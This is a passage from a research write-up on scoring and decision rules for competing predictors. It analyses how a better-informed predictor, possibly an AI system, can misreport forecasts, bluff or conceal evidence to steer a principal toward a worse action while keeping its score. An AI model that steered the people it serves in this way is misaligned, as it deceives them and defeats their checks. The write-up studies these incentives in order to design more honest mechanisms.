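In a variant of the example where the safe action succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, misreporting improves the principal's decision. If both predictors are honest, the principal takes the risky action in the bad state, because the weaker predictor's forecast of 0.5 overrides the stronger predictor's well-founded 0.1. This is the winner's curse in its original form, where the less informed forecast prevails when it is too optimistic. A strategic weaker predictor would avoid the loss by reporting 0.65 for both actions, and the principal would again choose correctly.

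### The mean rule: the choice can be wrong too

If the safe action again has a 0.6 chance of success and the principal averages the forecasts, honest reports still lead to the right choice, because the average forecast for the risky action is 0.7 in the good state and 0.3 in the bad one. But the stronger predictor can now lower the average for the safe action with a false forecast, which won't be scored if the principal takes the risky action instead. The next table covers only the bad state, in which the risky action has a 0.1 chance of success.

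| Stronger predictor's reports (safe, risky) | Weaker predictor's reports (safe, risky) | Averages (safe, risky) | Action taken | Stronger predictor's zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3 | Safe | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.16 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.325, 0.33 | Risky | +0.353 |
| 0.05, 0.16 | 0.62, 0.5 | 0.335, 0.33 | Safe | −1.144 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.5 | Safe | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.475, 0.5 | Risky | +1.758 |

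Against an honest rival, the stronger predictor can report 0.05 for the safe action and 0.16 for the risky one. The principal then takes the risky action, and the principal's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. The stronger predictor's forecast for the risky action is only slightly off, so it still earns nearly all of the 0.368 that an honest forecast for that action would have earned.

A weaker rival that foresees this can punish it by raising its forecast for the safe action from 0.6 to 0.62. The principal then takes the safe action, and the stronger predictor loses 1.144 for giving a 5% chance to an action that succeeds 60% of the time. If the stronger predictor turned out to be honest, the weaker one would lose less than 0.001 by raising its forecast.

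The stronger predictor could adapt in turn by reporting 0.01 and 0.14, which would get the risky action taken again and earn it 0.361. If the weaker predictor then raised its safe forecast to 0.64, the stronger one would lose 2.09. Each predictor gains by staying just ahead of the other, so any equilibrium probably requires both to randomize their reports. The principal could then still sometimes end up with the wrong action.

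The weaker predictor also has an incentive to misreport. If it were sure its rival would be honest, it could report 0.9 for the risky action. The average in the bad state would be 0.5, still too low for the principal to take the risky action. The weaker predictor's forecast would then match its better-informed rival's on whichever action the principal took, so it would lose nothing in either state. But the stronger predictor could exploit this by lowering its forecast for the safe action to 0.35, as in the last row of the table. Under the mean rule, then, honesty may not be the best reply for either predictor, and the principal may take the wrong action.

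### Could a better mechanism restore honesty?

Hudson looked for a solution for the case where one predictor has private information, but did not find one. The project's report on Manifund, a website through which donors fund research, lists this as the only hoped-for result that the project did not deliver. Computer science professors had told Hudson that the problem was complex enough to need a separate paper. After working on it extensively, Hudson came to think that a solution is unlikely to exist without further, unrealistic assumptions.

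This is an informed judgement, not a proof of impossibility, but the example with the safe and risky actions does rule out a large class of mechanisms. Suppose the decision rule picks the right action in both states when reports are honest, and a strictly proper score depends only on forecasts for the action taken. The weaker predictor's forecast for the risky action is then scored only in the good state, where the true value is 0.9. Raising that forecast slightly above 0.5 improves its score, unless such a small change alters the principal's choice. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium under the optimistic rule, the mean rule or any similar rule whose choice stays the same when reports change very slightly.

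The argument doesn't cover principals who choose at random, or payments that depend on forecasts for actions not taken. It also doesn't rule out mechanisms that, like the optimistic rule in this example, guarantee the right decision without full honesty.

Impossibility results for related problems don't settle the question either. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that classical proper scoring rules, which score each forecast by itself, generally fail to elicit correct performative forecasts. Dynomight argues that no payout function can make traders bid their true beliefs if a low price cancels their bets. The proof compares two sets of beliefs that differ only about cases in which the market cancels the bet. A trader would bid the same amount under both, so the bid can't reveal the trader's overall belief.

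The weaker predictor's reports hide information in the same way. Under the optimistic rule, it would report 0.75 for the risky action whether the chance of success in the bad state was 10% or 30%. But as So8res pointed out in reply to Dynomight, prices or forecasts can be wrong and still rank the options correctly.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that decisions suffer as well. In its main example, a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly harm national welfare. Traders believe the bull will be approved only if the economy is strong, so they pay more for contracts that depend on approval, and the market approves it. These traders are unsure about the economy and treat the market's decision as a clue. A predictor with all of its rival's evidence would not need that clue, so the argument applies more naturally to predictors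 that each hold part of the evidence.

Such pairs also have a problem that honesty would not solve. Suppose the risky action has a 90% chance of success if two independent tests both come back good, and a 10% chance otherwise. Each test is equally likely to come back good or bad, and one predictor sees only the first result while the other sees only the second. If both results are good, each predictor honestly reports 0.5. The principal then takes the safe action under either rule, even though the risky one has a 90% chance of success. Letting the predictors see each other's forecasts and report again might help them combine what they know.

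A principal can get honest answers from unequally informed predictors if it gives up symmetric scoring. In a comment on *Conditional prediction with zero-sum training*, an early post about Hudson's method, Oesterheld suggested having one predictor recommend an action and the other forecast what will happen if the principal follows the recommendation. The first earns a utility-based reward, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, and the second receives an ordinary proper score. The two don't compete, so each does best by being honest, whatever the other knows.

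In the example, a stronger predictor with the first job would recommend the right action in both states. When the weaker predictor saw it recommend the risky action, it would infer a 0.9 chance of success and forecast accurately. If they swapped jobs, the weaker predictor would always recommend the safe action, and the principal would succeed 60% of the time instead of 75%.

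## How does the principal's way of deciding limit or help steering?

The stronger predictor can steer the principal by making the action it wants look better than it is, making the best action look worse, or both. As earlier examples showed, overstating an action hurts the predictor's score because the principal then takes that action and the forecast is scored, but understating the best action carries no penalty if it works, since the principal doesn't take that action and the forecast is never scored. Decision rules differ mainly in how far a predictor can move the principal by understating the best action alone.

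### What steering earns under four rules

In the earlier two-action example, a good outcome has a true chance of 0.8 under action 1 and 0.5 under action 2, and the weaker predictor reports 0.75 and 0.1. Suppose those reports are fixed and the stronger predictor knows them. If it reports honestly, the principal takes action 1 and the stronger predictor earns a zero-sum log score of 0.007.

Besides the optimistic and mean rules, the principal could pick one of the two predictors at random and take the action that predictor rates highest. Hudson proves that this random rule also leads to the best action when both predictors know the truth. A principal who knows which predictor is stronger may instead want to follow that one every time. The table gives the stronger predictor's best steering reports under each rule, in whole percentage points.

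| Rule | Stronger predictor's reports (action 1, action 2) | Action taken | Its zero-sum score | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, honest reports | 0.8, 0.5 | 1 | 0.007 | 80% |
| Optimistic | 0.75, 0.76 | 2 | 0.353 | 50% |
| Mean | 0, 0.66 | 2 | 0.457 | 50% |
| One predictor at random | 0.64, 0.65 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.205 | 65% |
| Follow the stronger | 0.4, 0.5 | 2 | 0.511 | 50% |

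Finer reports would raise the scores under the first three rules slightly, to 0.367, 0.464 and 0.208.

Under the optimistic rule, a low forecast for action 1 has little effect, because the principal still uses the weaker predictor's 0.75. The stronger predictor has to claim more than 75% for action 2, which has a 50% chance, and so gives up 0.158 of the 0.511 it could earn there with an honest forecast. Under the mean rule, a false forecast of zero lowers the average for action 1 to 0.375. The stronger predictor then only needs to claim 0.66 for action 2, and gives up only 0.054.

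Under the random rule, the principal follows the weaker predictor half the time and takes action 1, so the stronger predictor is also scored on its forecast for action 1. To steer, it must rank action 2 first, but errors in either forecast lower its score, so it does best by putting both near 0.65, the average of the two true chances. If the principal instead always follows the stronger predictor, steering doesn't lower that predictor's score. It can give any forecast below 0.5 for action 1 and an honest forecast for action 2.

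None of the four rules deters steering here, because the weaker predictor is wrong by 40 percentage points about action 2. The rules differ more when its error is small. In an earlier case, the true chances are 0.8 and 0.1, and the weaker predictor reports 0.8 and 0.15. The stronger predictor could gain at most 0.011 from action 2, but the principal would lose 70 percentage points. To steer under the optimistic rule, the stronger predictor would have to report 0.81 for action 2, and it would end up 1.18 behind its rival. It would lose 0.68 by steering under the mean rule and 0.28 under the random rule. Only a principal who always follows the stronger predictor would end up with action 2, because the predictor could then gain the full 0.011 by understating action 1's chance.

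### A limit on the loss under the optimistic rule

The same reasoning gives a general bound when there are two outcomes and the principal wants the good one. Let action 1 be the best action and action 2 the one the stronger predictor wants. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true chances of a good outcome under actions 1 and 2, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weaker predictor's reports of those chances. Let r₂ be the stronger predictor's report on action 2, and G the score gap on action 2. Suppose first that the weaker predictor does not overrate action 2, so w₂ ≤ q₂.

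The principal takes action 2 only if some forecast for it is at least w₁. If w₂ is at least w₁, then q₂ is too, and the principal loses at most q₁ − w₁. Otherwise the stronger predictor must supply that forecast, so r₂ must be at least w₁. If r₂ is also at most q₂, the loss is again at most q₁ − w₁.

The remaining possibility is that the stronger predictor overstates action 2. Its expected cost is the divergence between the true chance and the report. For the log score, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this cost is at least 2(r₂ − q₂)². The stronger predictor can always earn at least zero by being honest, so it will not pay more than G to steer. Therefore

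r₂ − q₂ ≤ √(G/2).

Since r₂ is at least w₁, the principal's loss satisfies

q₁ − q₂ ≤ (q₁ − w₁) + √(G/2).

The principal loses at most the amount by which the weaker predictor underrates the best action plus the square root of half the score gap. Under the Brier score, this square root is the weaker predictor's error on action 2, so the loss is at most the sum of the two errors.

The inequality still holds if the weaker predictor overrates action 2, because Pinsker's inequality also limits w₂ − q₂ to √(G/2). But the stronger predictor may then not need to lie, a problem discussed below.

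The bound is loose for large errors. In the two-action example, it allows a loss of 0.56 under the log score and 0.45 under the Brier score, while the actual loss is 0.30. The bound is more useful for small errors. With a gap of 0.011 and an accurate forecast for the best action, the principal can lose at most about 7 percentage points, which rules out the 70-point loss in the second case.

The random rule has a similar bound, provided the weaker predictor ranks the best action first. To steer, the stronger predictor must misreport its two forecasts by enough in total to close the gap between q₁ and q₂, and each forecast has an even chance of counting. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both shows that the stronger predictor can gain from steering only if q₁ − q₂ is at most √G. Since the principal takes the worse action only half the time, the expected loss is at most √G/2. The bound no longer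 holds if the weaker predictor ranks a bad action first, and the principal then takes that action at least half the time even if both predictors are honest.

No such bound exists for a principal who always follows the stronger predictor. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 0.99 for action 1 and 0.01 for action 2, and the weaker predictor reports 0.99 and 0.02. The stronger predictor gains 0.003 in score by reporting 0 for action 1 and the honest 0.01 for action 2, and the principal's chance of a good outcome falls from 99% to 1%. A smaller error by the weaker predictor would shrink the gain but not the harm. The weaker predictor only supplies a benchmark for the score, so the principal faces the problem Othman and Sandholm found with a lone predictor.

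A principal can safely follow one expert only if the expert's payment reflects the principal's own values, as Oesterheld and Conitzer propose in *Decision Scoring Rules*.

The mean rule falls between these cases. If the stronger predictor falsely reports 0 for action 1, the principal takes action 2 as long as r₂ + w₂ exceeds w₁. When the weaker predictor is nearly accurate, the stronger one can therefore steer the principal to any action more than about half as likely to succeed as the best one, while reporting honestly on that action. For example, suppose the true chances are 0.9 and 0.5, and the weaker predictor reports 0.9 and 0.45. If the stronger predictor reports 0 and 0.5, the averages are 0.45 and 0.475, so the principal takes action 2. The stronger predictor gains 0.005, while the principal's chance of success falls by 40 percentage points. Under the optimistic rule, the stronger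 predictor would have to report 0.91 for action 2 and would lose 0.553.

Under the mean rule, as in the example with the safe and risky actions, a rival that foresees the lie and counters it protects the principal. Hudson's proof for this rule covers only two predictors because it depends on a single predictor being able to undo another's falsely low forecast. With three or more, the others may pull the average so low that no single predictor can correct it. With two unequal predictors, the weaker one would have to correct for the stronger one's lie.

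Under the mean rule, the stronger predictor can lie without penalty, but a little randomness makes this riskier. The 2024 version of Hudson's paper proposes averaging the forecasts most of the time but occasionally leaving one predictor out. Suppose the principal averages 90% of the time and follows each predictor alone 5% of the time. In the original example, the stronger predictor can no longer report zero for action 1, because the principal will sometimes follow the weaker predictor and take that action. The stronger predictor's log score would then be negative infinity. Its best steering reports become 0.04 and 0.70, and its expected gain falls from 0.457 to 0.30, which is still far more than the 0.007 it gets for honesty.

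### Could the principal demand a higher forecast?

Since steering under the optimistic rule requires an exaggerated forecast, the principal might discount forecasts that favour a change of plan. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a related problem with one agent. The agent knows the chance that an action will succeed, receives a proper score for its forecast, and gets a fixed extra benefit if the principal approves the action. If the principal approves whenever the forecast is above the break-even chance, an agent who knows the true chance is just below it has an incentive to exaggerate.

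The principal can set the bar for approval above the break-even point, at the forecast where an agent at the break-even point would lose exactly as much expected score by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. Only agents above the break-even point then benefit from reaching the bar, so the principal approves the right actions even though some forecasts are inflated. The method works for every strictly proper score and any distribution of beliefs, but only if the benefit of approval is no greater than what the break-even agent would lose by claiming certainty.

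When two predictors compete, the benefit of approval is the extra score gap, which can be very large. In the two-action example, a bar of 0.90 for action 2 would deter a stronger predictor that believes 50%, but one that believed 51% would still gain by reporting 0.90. To approve action 2 only when its true chance is at least 80%, the principal would need a bar of about 99.99% under the log score. Under the Brier score no bar would work, because a predictor that believed 80% would gain 0.49 from its rival's forecast of 0.1 and lose only 0.04 by claiming certainty.

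The method is more practical when the weaker predictor is closer to the truth. If that predictor reported 0.7 for action 2 instead of 0.1, the log-score bar would be about 0.87. The principal can estimate the bar from the weaker predictor's reports, but those reports would determine how hard it is for the rival to change the plan. This gives the weaker predictor a new reason to misreport.

### When the weaker predictor is too optimistic

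Under the optimistic rule, the principal ignores a stronger predictor's justified warnings, as the earlier winner's-curse example showed. Suppose the true chances are again 0.8 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2, but the weaker predictor reports 0.75 and 0.85. Even if the stronger predictor honestly reports 0.8 and 0.5, the principal takes action 2, because the weaker predictor's 0.85 is the highest forecast.

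The stronger predictor has no incentive to stop the principal from choosing action 2, where it earns 0.337 by being honest. To prevent that choice, it would have to report at least 0.86 for action 1, and it would then lose 0.006. Hudson's theorem relies on predictors having a reason to correct their own exaggerations, but a predictor that sincerely believes its overestimate has no such reason.

The mean rule would allow the stronger predictor to prevent the mistake. With honest reports, the averages are 0.775 for action 1 and 0.675 for action 2, so the principal takes action 1. But the stronger predictor prefers action 2, and it can get the principal to choose action 2 by reporting 0 for action 1. Averaging helps in this case only if the stronger predictor has some reason other than its score to be honest.

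The optimistic rule also does worse as the list of actions grows, because it selects the largest overestimates. Suppose the best action has a 60% chance of success, which both predictors know, and 1,000 others each have a 50% chance. The weaker predictor's errors on those others are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points. It will typically rate about 23 of them above 60%, with the highest at about 66%. The principal chooses that one and lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If the stronger predictor honestly reports 50% for it, the average is about 58%, so the mean rule would have chosen the best action.

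This loss is within the bound derived above, since the error on the chosen action is about 16 points. The bound limits the loss from the weaker predictor's mistakes, but the principal can still act on them.

### Why seeking disagreement fails

Hudson describes another rule, which gives equally informed predictors a strict incentive to be honest about every action. If the two forecasts differ for any actions, the principal takes one of those actions. If they agree about every action, the principal takes the best one. A lie about any action then creates a disagreement, which the principal tests by taking an action on which the forecasts differ. Complete honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, so the principal never actually has to choose an action because of a disagreement.

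With unequal predictors, honest forecasts routinely differ. In the two-action example they differ for both actions, and the rule doesn't determine which to take. Hudson warns that even slight errors or noise make the choice random, regardless of what the principal wants. Under the optimistic or mean rule, by contrast, slight noise normally still leads to an action close to the best.

A stronger predictor can also control which action the principal takes. If it copies the weaker predictor's 0.75 for action 1 and honestly reports 0.5 for action 2, the two disagree only about action 2, so the principal must take it and the stronger predictor earns the full 0.511. With a thousand actions, it could copy its rival on 999 and disagree only on the one that earns it the most. This works however bad that action is, so the rule doesn't bound the principal's loss either.

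Treating small differences as agreement would not solve the problem. If the principal ignored differences of up to 10 percentage points, the honest forecasts would count as agreeing for action 1 but not for action 2. That would lead the principal to action 2, where the weaker predictor makes its largest mistake, even if the stronger predictor did not lie.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a mechanism meant to make predictors report only the distinctions between outcomes that matter for a decision. One predictor proposes a grouping of outcomes and a forecast. The other may answer with its own forecast or first split the groups further. The principal then uses the optimistic rule. A predictor earns a bonus if it changes the decision by splitting groups, so the mechanism multiplies the forecasting score whenever the two forecasts favour different actions,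 so that a predictor loses more by lying than it could gain from any bonus.

The proof assumes that both predictors have the same beliefs, and in the experiments the same model plays every expert. With unequal predictors, the multiplier would also apply to honest disagreements. Under the Brier score, the formula gives an honest stronger predictor an expected 8 points whenever the two rankings differ and the rival is wrong about the chosen action, whether by one percentage point or by forty. In the two-action example, steering with a report of 0.76 for action 2 would earn 0.092 under the Brier score without the multiplier. The multiplier of about 18 raises this to 1.70, while honesty still earns 0.0025 because both honest forecasts favour action 1.

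### Who sees whose report?

So far the stronger predictor has known its rival's reports in advance, as it would if it reported second. If both submit sealed reports, it has to guess how high a forecast it needs. Under the optimistic rule, a wrong guess does little harm to its score. The stronger predictor can report an honest 0.8 for action 1 and 0.85 for action 2, which earns 0.174 if the principal takes action 2. If the weaker predictor reported 0.9 for action 1, the principal takes action 1, and the stronger predictor is scored on an accurate forecast. Under the mean rule, a predictor that fails to steer the principal is scored on its false forecast for the best action, so sealed reports deter steering more than they do under the optimistic rule.

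Suppose instead that the stronger predictor reports first and the weaker one sees its forecasts. If the weaker predictor trusts its own forecast of 0.1 for action 2 and sees a rival forecast of 0.76, it has no incentive to interfere, because it expects to outscore its rival by 0.987 if that action is chosen. If it instead trusts its rival completely and copies every forecast, the two scores are always equal. Neither steering nor accuracy then gives the stronger predictor an advantage, so it has no reason to prefer the truth to any other report.

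The order of reports matters even more for unconditional predictions, where the principal simply asks what will happen and people react to the answer. Hudson considered having one designated predictor report first and making its forecast public. The other predictor sees that forecast and then submits its own, which stays hidden until the outcome is known, so only the first forecast can influence events.

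If both predictors know how people will react, the hidden one can always forecast the result correctly. The public one then loses unless its forecast is a fixed point, one that remains accurate after people react. Hudson proved that, if fixed points exist, both predictors report the same one in every equilibrium, and neither prefers one fixed point to another. This is hard to achieve with a lone predictor. According to the summary of Oesterheld and colleagues' paper listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, special scoring rules can bring a lone predictor's best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if its influence is limited and there are only two outcomes. With more than two outcomes, this is impossible.

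Some fixed points are much worse than others, as the bank-run example showed. But neither predictor has a reason to choose a harmful fixed point over a harmless one, at least when the two are equally matched.

That indifference disappears if the public predictor is the stronger one. In the bank-run example, the fixed points were 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the weaker, hidden predictor correctly judges how depositors will react to a forecast of 10%, but thinks a forecast of 90% would lead to a run only 60% of the time. The stronger predictor earns nothing by publishing 10% and 0.226 by publishing 90%, so it prefers the forecast that makes a run likely. It might even publish a forecast that isn't a fixed point, if its rival's error about the reaction to that forecast is larger than the forecast's own error.

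If the public predictor is the weaker one, the stronger predictor can't steer the outcome, because its report stays hidden until the event is over, so its best strategy is complete honesty. But the public has to act on the worse forecast and sees the better one too late to use it. The weaker predictor may also steer to limit its losses. If it knows it predicts panics well and calm periods badly, it will prefer to publish the 90% forecast.

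Choosing at random whose forecast to publish can reward steering even when the predictors are equally skilled. Hudson proved that under random choice, for every forecast other than equal odds on all outcomes, some pattern of public reaction makes that forecast a fixed point but not an equilibrium. Suppose a published forecast of 20% leads to a 20% chance of the event, a published forecast of 30% leads to a 90% chance, and both predictors plan to report 20%. One of them switches to 30%. If its forecast is published, the event becomes likely and it beats its rival by 0.352. If its rival's forecast is published, it loses by 0.026. On average it gains 0.163. Both predictors understand the public equally well, but only the one that switches knows about the switch.

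## Can repeated reporting close the gap?

A principal could let the predictors see each other's forecasts and revise their own before it decides. Hudson doubts that any mechanism can get honest first reports from predictors with private information, but conjectures that repetition could make up for this. The conjecture is that if the predictors share a prior and each receives a private signal, then under some scoring rule and decision rule their repeated public predictions would converge to the belief that best fits their combined evidence. Hudson hasn't proved this, and the difficulty is that a predictor might report falsely in an early round so that its rival makes a larger mistake later.

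### What honest predictors learn from each other

The conjecture draws on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. He proved that if two people share a prior and their current forecasts are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the forecasts must be equal. In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis first analysed a way to reach this common knowledge, which they describe again in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). The two people take turns stating their forecasts. After each statement, the listener rules out every state of the world in which the speaker would have stated a different forecast. With finitely many possible states, the exchange always ends in agreement.

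This process solves the problem in an earlier example, in which a risky action has a 90% chance of success if two independent tests both come back good and a 10% chance otherwise. Each predictor sees one result, and both results are good. The first predictor reports 50%. It would have reported 10% after a bad result, so the second predictor now knows that both results are good and reports 90%. The first predictor then concludes the same and reports 90% too. The principal takes the risky action instead of the safe one.

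If one predictor has all of the other's evidence, a single honest report from it is enough to close the gap, because the weaker predictor can do no better than adopt the stronger one's forecast.

But agreement doesn't guarantee that the predictors have pooled their evidence. Suppose instead that the risky action has a 90% chance of success if the two results match and a 10% chance if they differ. Each predictor reports 50% whatever its own result, so neither learns anything from the other. They agree on 50% forever, although their combined evidence would justify either 90% or 10%. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a similar example with coin flips and prove that close agreement implies an accurate forecast if the signals are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other.

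Agreement can also be temporary. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give an example in which two rational people both say 25% twice and then both say 75%. Each repetition of 25% rules out some possibilities, until one person has learned enough to change their forecast. A principal who stopped the exchange at the first agreement would act on 25% instead of 75%.

Each predictor also needs to know what kind of evidence the other might have. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example in which a true hypothesis and two rival explanations each start with a probability of one third. One expert has ruled out the first rival explanation, another has ruled out the second, and both report 50% for the hypothesis. If they know they have ruled out different explanations, they both move to 100%. If they wrongly believe their evidence overlaps completely, they stay at 50%.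 If they are unsure how much it overlaps, they can settle on about 69%. Two AI systems from different developers could easily be unsure how much their evidence overlaps, because neither may know what the other was trained on.

### When a false early report pays

The closest analysis of dishonest exchanges comes from research on prediction markets. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies a market run by a scoring rule, which Hanson designed. Traders take turns replacing the current forecast, and each receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader with only one turn does best by being honest, but a trader with two turns may prefer to mislead the others and then profit by correcting their mistakes.

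In one of their examples, two traders forecast whether two coins have both landed heads. Each sees one coin. The first trader reports, then the second, then the first again. If the first trader sees tails, it knows the event is impossible, but it may pretend to have seen heads by reporting 50%. When the coins are fair and the first trader can only report honestly or bluff this way, there is an equilibrium in which it bluffs one third of the time after seeing tails. If the second trader has seen heads, it allows for this and reports 75% instead of 100%.

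The bluff lowers the first trader's log score by 0.693. Half the time, the second trader has seen heads and raises the forecast to 75%, and the first trader then gains 1.386 by correcting it to zero. That gain averages 0.693, so the first trader breaks even. If the second trader were more trusting, bluffing would raise the first trader's expected score. The final forecast is correct either way, but a principal who acted before the last turn could be badly misled.

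Whether traders bluff depends on how their signals are related. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the only equilibrium if the signals are informative and, given the outcome, independent. For example, two customers may each see whether their own product from the same batch breaks, and the chance of that depends on whether the manufacturer used good materials. Their signals partly overlap, so each customer wants to report before the other takes the profit.

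The two coins are independent of each other, and together they determine the outcome. With signals of this kind, honesty is generally not an equilibrium if a trader moves more than once, and no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. A trader prefers to wait, because the other trader's report makes its own evidence more valuable. The two medical tests work the same way. Learning one result reduces the expected Brier penalty by 0.04 for a predictor with no results, and by 0.08 for a predictor that already has the other result.

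According to the University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, Dimitrov and Sami proposed in 2008 to discourage bluffing by charging for later trades. Chen and colleagues analyse a version that shrinks both gains and losses as trading continues. They prove that, for two traders with independent signals, the forecast then approaches the one that pools both traders' information exponentially fast. In the coin example, an added calculation shows that halving the payment for the last turn would cut the rate of bluffing after tails from one in three to one in fifteen.

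In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) go further and design markets in which traders are always truthful, but whoever funds such a market must accept a larger worst-case loss.

### Does the truth come out eventually?

Even if traders bluff, the market may eventually reach the right forecast. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proves that when any finite number of traders can keep revising the forecast indefinitely, it converges to the best pooled forecast in every equilibrium, provided that what they are forecasting is "separable". This condition rules out cases like the matching tests, in which everyone can hold the same forecast while the truth remains uncertain. The example in which both tests must be good is separable. If the condition fails, the evidence stays unpooled for some prior and some equilibrium.

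The proof relies on traders seeking profit. Suppose the forecasts settled while the public record still left the answer uncertain. Separability means that some trader's evidence would improve the forecast by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero. That trader could profit by using the evidence, so the settled forecasts can't be an equilibrium.

The result depends on what the traders know and how they reason. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in private information can destroy separability, although pooling works for nearly every question if traders can buy extra signals cheaply enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that pooling can fail even for separable questions if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. In that case, the market's opening forecast can affect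 how much of the traders' information is pooled.

Ostrovsky's theorem comes close to Hudson's conjecture, but it concerns a single forecast that the market always scores. With conditional predictions, a trader earns nothing by improving the forecast for an action that the principal doesn't take, so an error in that forecast can persist.

Hanson's market also pays out more than it takes in, which brings back the incentive to steer. Together, the traders earn the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. Suppose the market opens with the average forecasts in the two-test example, 60% for the safe action and 30% for the risky one. If at least one test result is bad, the traders can earn nothing on the safe action. By correcting the risky action's forecast to 10%, they can share an expected 0.116 in log score if the principal takes that action, so both would benefit from the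 worse decision. Hudson's zero-sum score removes this shared incentive, but it also removes the payment that encourages traders to reveal what they know.

### Concealment under a zero-sum score

If the principal scores and uses only the final reports, earlier reports can't change the value of the zero-sum game between the predictors. The stronger predictor can keep its advantage by revealing nothing, and the weaker one can keep that advantage from growing by ignoring what the stronger one says. In the earlier private-information example, the optimistic rule gave the stronger predictor an average advantage of 0.063. Any amount of unscored discussion would leave that figure unchanged, so the stronger predictor has no incentive to share its evidence.

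Scoring every round creates a conflict between using information and hiding it. In the 1960s, Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated zero-sum games in which only one player knows a fact that determines the payoffs. The informed player can use the fact to earn more in one round, but its moves then help its opponent work it out. They proved that, over a very long run, the informed player gets its best average payoff by revealing some amount at the start, possibly everything or nothing, and then playing as if it knew no more than its opponent. In some games it does best by revealing nothing, which requires ignoring the fact in every round.

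If the list of permitted reports is finite, the stronger predictor's average advantage from a single private fact eventually disappears, whether or not it reveals the fact. This follows from Aumann and Maschler's result because the zero-sum score gives neither predictor an advantage when both act on the same beliefs.

Over a few rounds, the incentive depends on which questions come first. Suppose the stronger predictor knows whether the chance of success is 90% or 10%, and its rival starts at 50%. If every round asks the same question about the same outcome, the stronger predictor earns a total of 0.368 by reporting honestly in the first round. Its rival then copies the forecast. The stronger predictor can't earn more by revealing its information slowly if the rival draws the right conclusions from each report.

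Now suppose that this question comes second, and that the same private fact also determines whether the chance of success in an earlier case is 55% or 45%. An honest report on the earlier case gains 0.005 but reveals the fact to the rival. Reporting 50% gains nothing but preserves an advantage of about 0.365 on the second question, slightly below 0.368 because the rival can learn a little from the first outcome. The stronger predictor therefore does better by hiding what it knows until more score is at stake. If the earlier decision matters more to the principal, the information comes too late to help where it is most needed.

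### Can a less capable predictor learn by repetition?

Aumann's theorem assumes that both sides reason perfectly from a common prior. A less capable predictor may not know what a rival's forecast implies, even if both have the same evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a weaker requirement. A model and a human take turns forecasting over many days, and each side's forecasts must be right on average, given what the other has just said. For example, on days when the human says 40% and the model replies 70%, the event should happen 70% of the time.

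If both sides meet this requirement over a long enough period, they agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For example, agreeing to within 10 percentage points on 90% of days takes at most 1,000 rounds. If they only have to agree on which action is best, to within 10% of the maximum possible benefit, the limit falls to 100. On the days when they agree, their final forecasts are also more accurate overall than either side's initial ones.

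*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) notes that earlier work of this kind left open whether the two sides pool all their information. Its protocols address this question and require each side only to learn from its own data and exchange predictions.

A weaker predictor can therefore benefit from a stronger one without understanding it. In the earlier two-action example, the weaker predictor estimates that action 2 has a 10% chance of success, while its rival correctly estimates 50%. The weaker predictor could learn from a record of similar disagreements to report 50%, even if it never discovers what it missed. The record would help little with a new kind of question.

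The record also can't expose lies about actions the principal never takes. These protocols show what two parties can achieve if they meet the accuracy requirements, but don't give a competitor a reason to meet them.

### What copying does to the check

A weaker predictor that copies an honest rival gives the principal a second accurate forecast but no independent check. It may also discard useful information of its own. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who notices how a patient reacts to touch, which a model can't easily take into account, so the doctor shouldn't always defer to the model even if it is more accurate on average.

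Copying also makes it cheaper for a dishonest rival to steer. In the two-action example, the true chances of success are 80% and 50%, and the weaker predictor first reports 75% and 10%. Suppose there are two scored rounds, and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast from either round. The stronger predictor first reports 75% and 76%, and the weaker one copies both numbers in the second round. The stronger predictor then corrects its forecast for action 2. This added calculation uses the log score:

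| Round | Stronger predictor's report on action 2 | Weaker predictor's report on action 2 | Stronger predictor's zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.158 |
| Total | | | 0.511 |

With a single round, the stronger predictor lost 0.158 by exaggerating enough to steer the principal. Here it recovers that loss when its rival repeats the exaggeration. It earns as much as if it had been honest about action 2 throughout, and the principal still takes the worse action.

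Using only the second-round forecasts to decide would not help. The stronger predictor could report 40% for action 1 and 50% for action 2 in both rounds. Once the weaker predictor copied these numbers, neither would tell the principal that action 1 has a better chance. The stronger predictor would earn 0.511, as it did when the principal followed it.

A small initial error by the weaker predictor no longer protects the principal either. In the earlier case with true chances of 80% and 10%, the optimistic rule deterred steering because the stronger predictor would have lost far more by lying than the 0.011 it could gain. If the weaker predictor copies the stronger one, the stronger one can gain the full 0.011 while the principal's chance of success falls by 70 percentage points.

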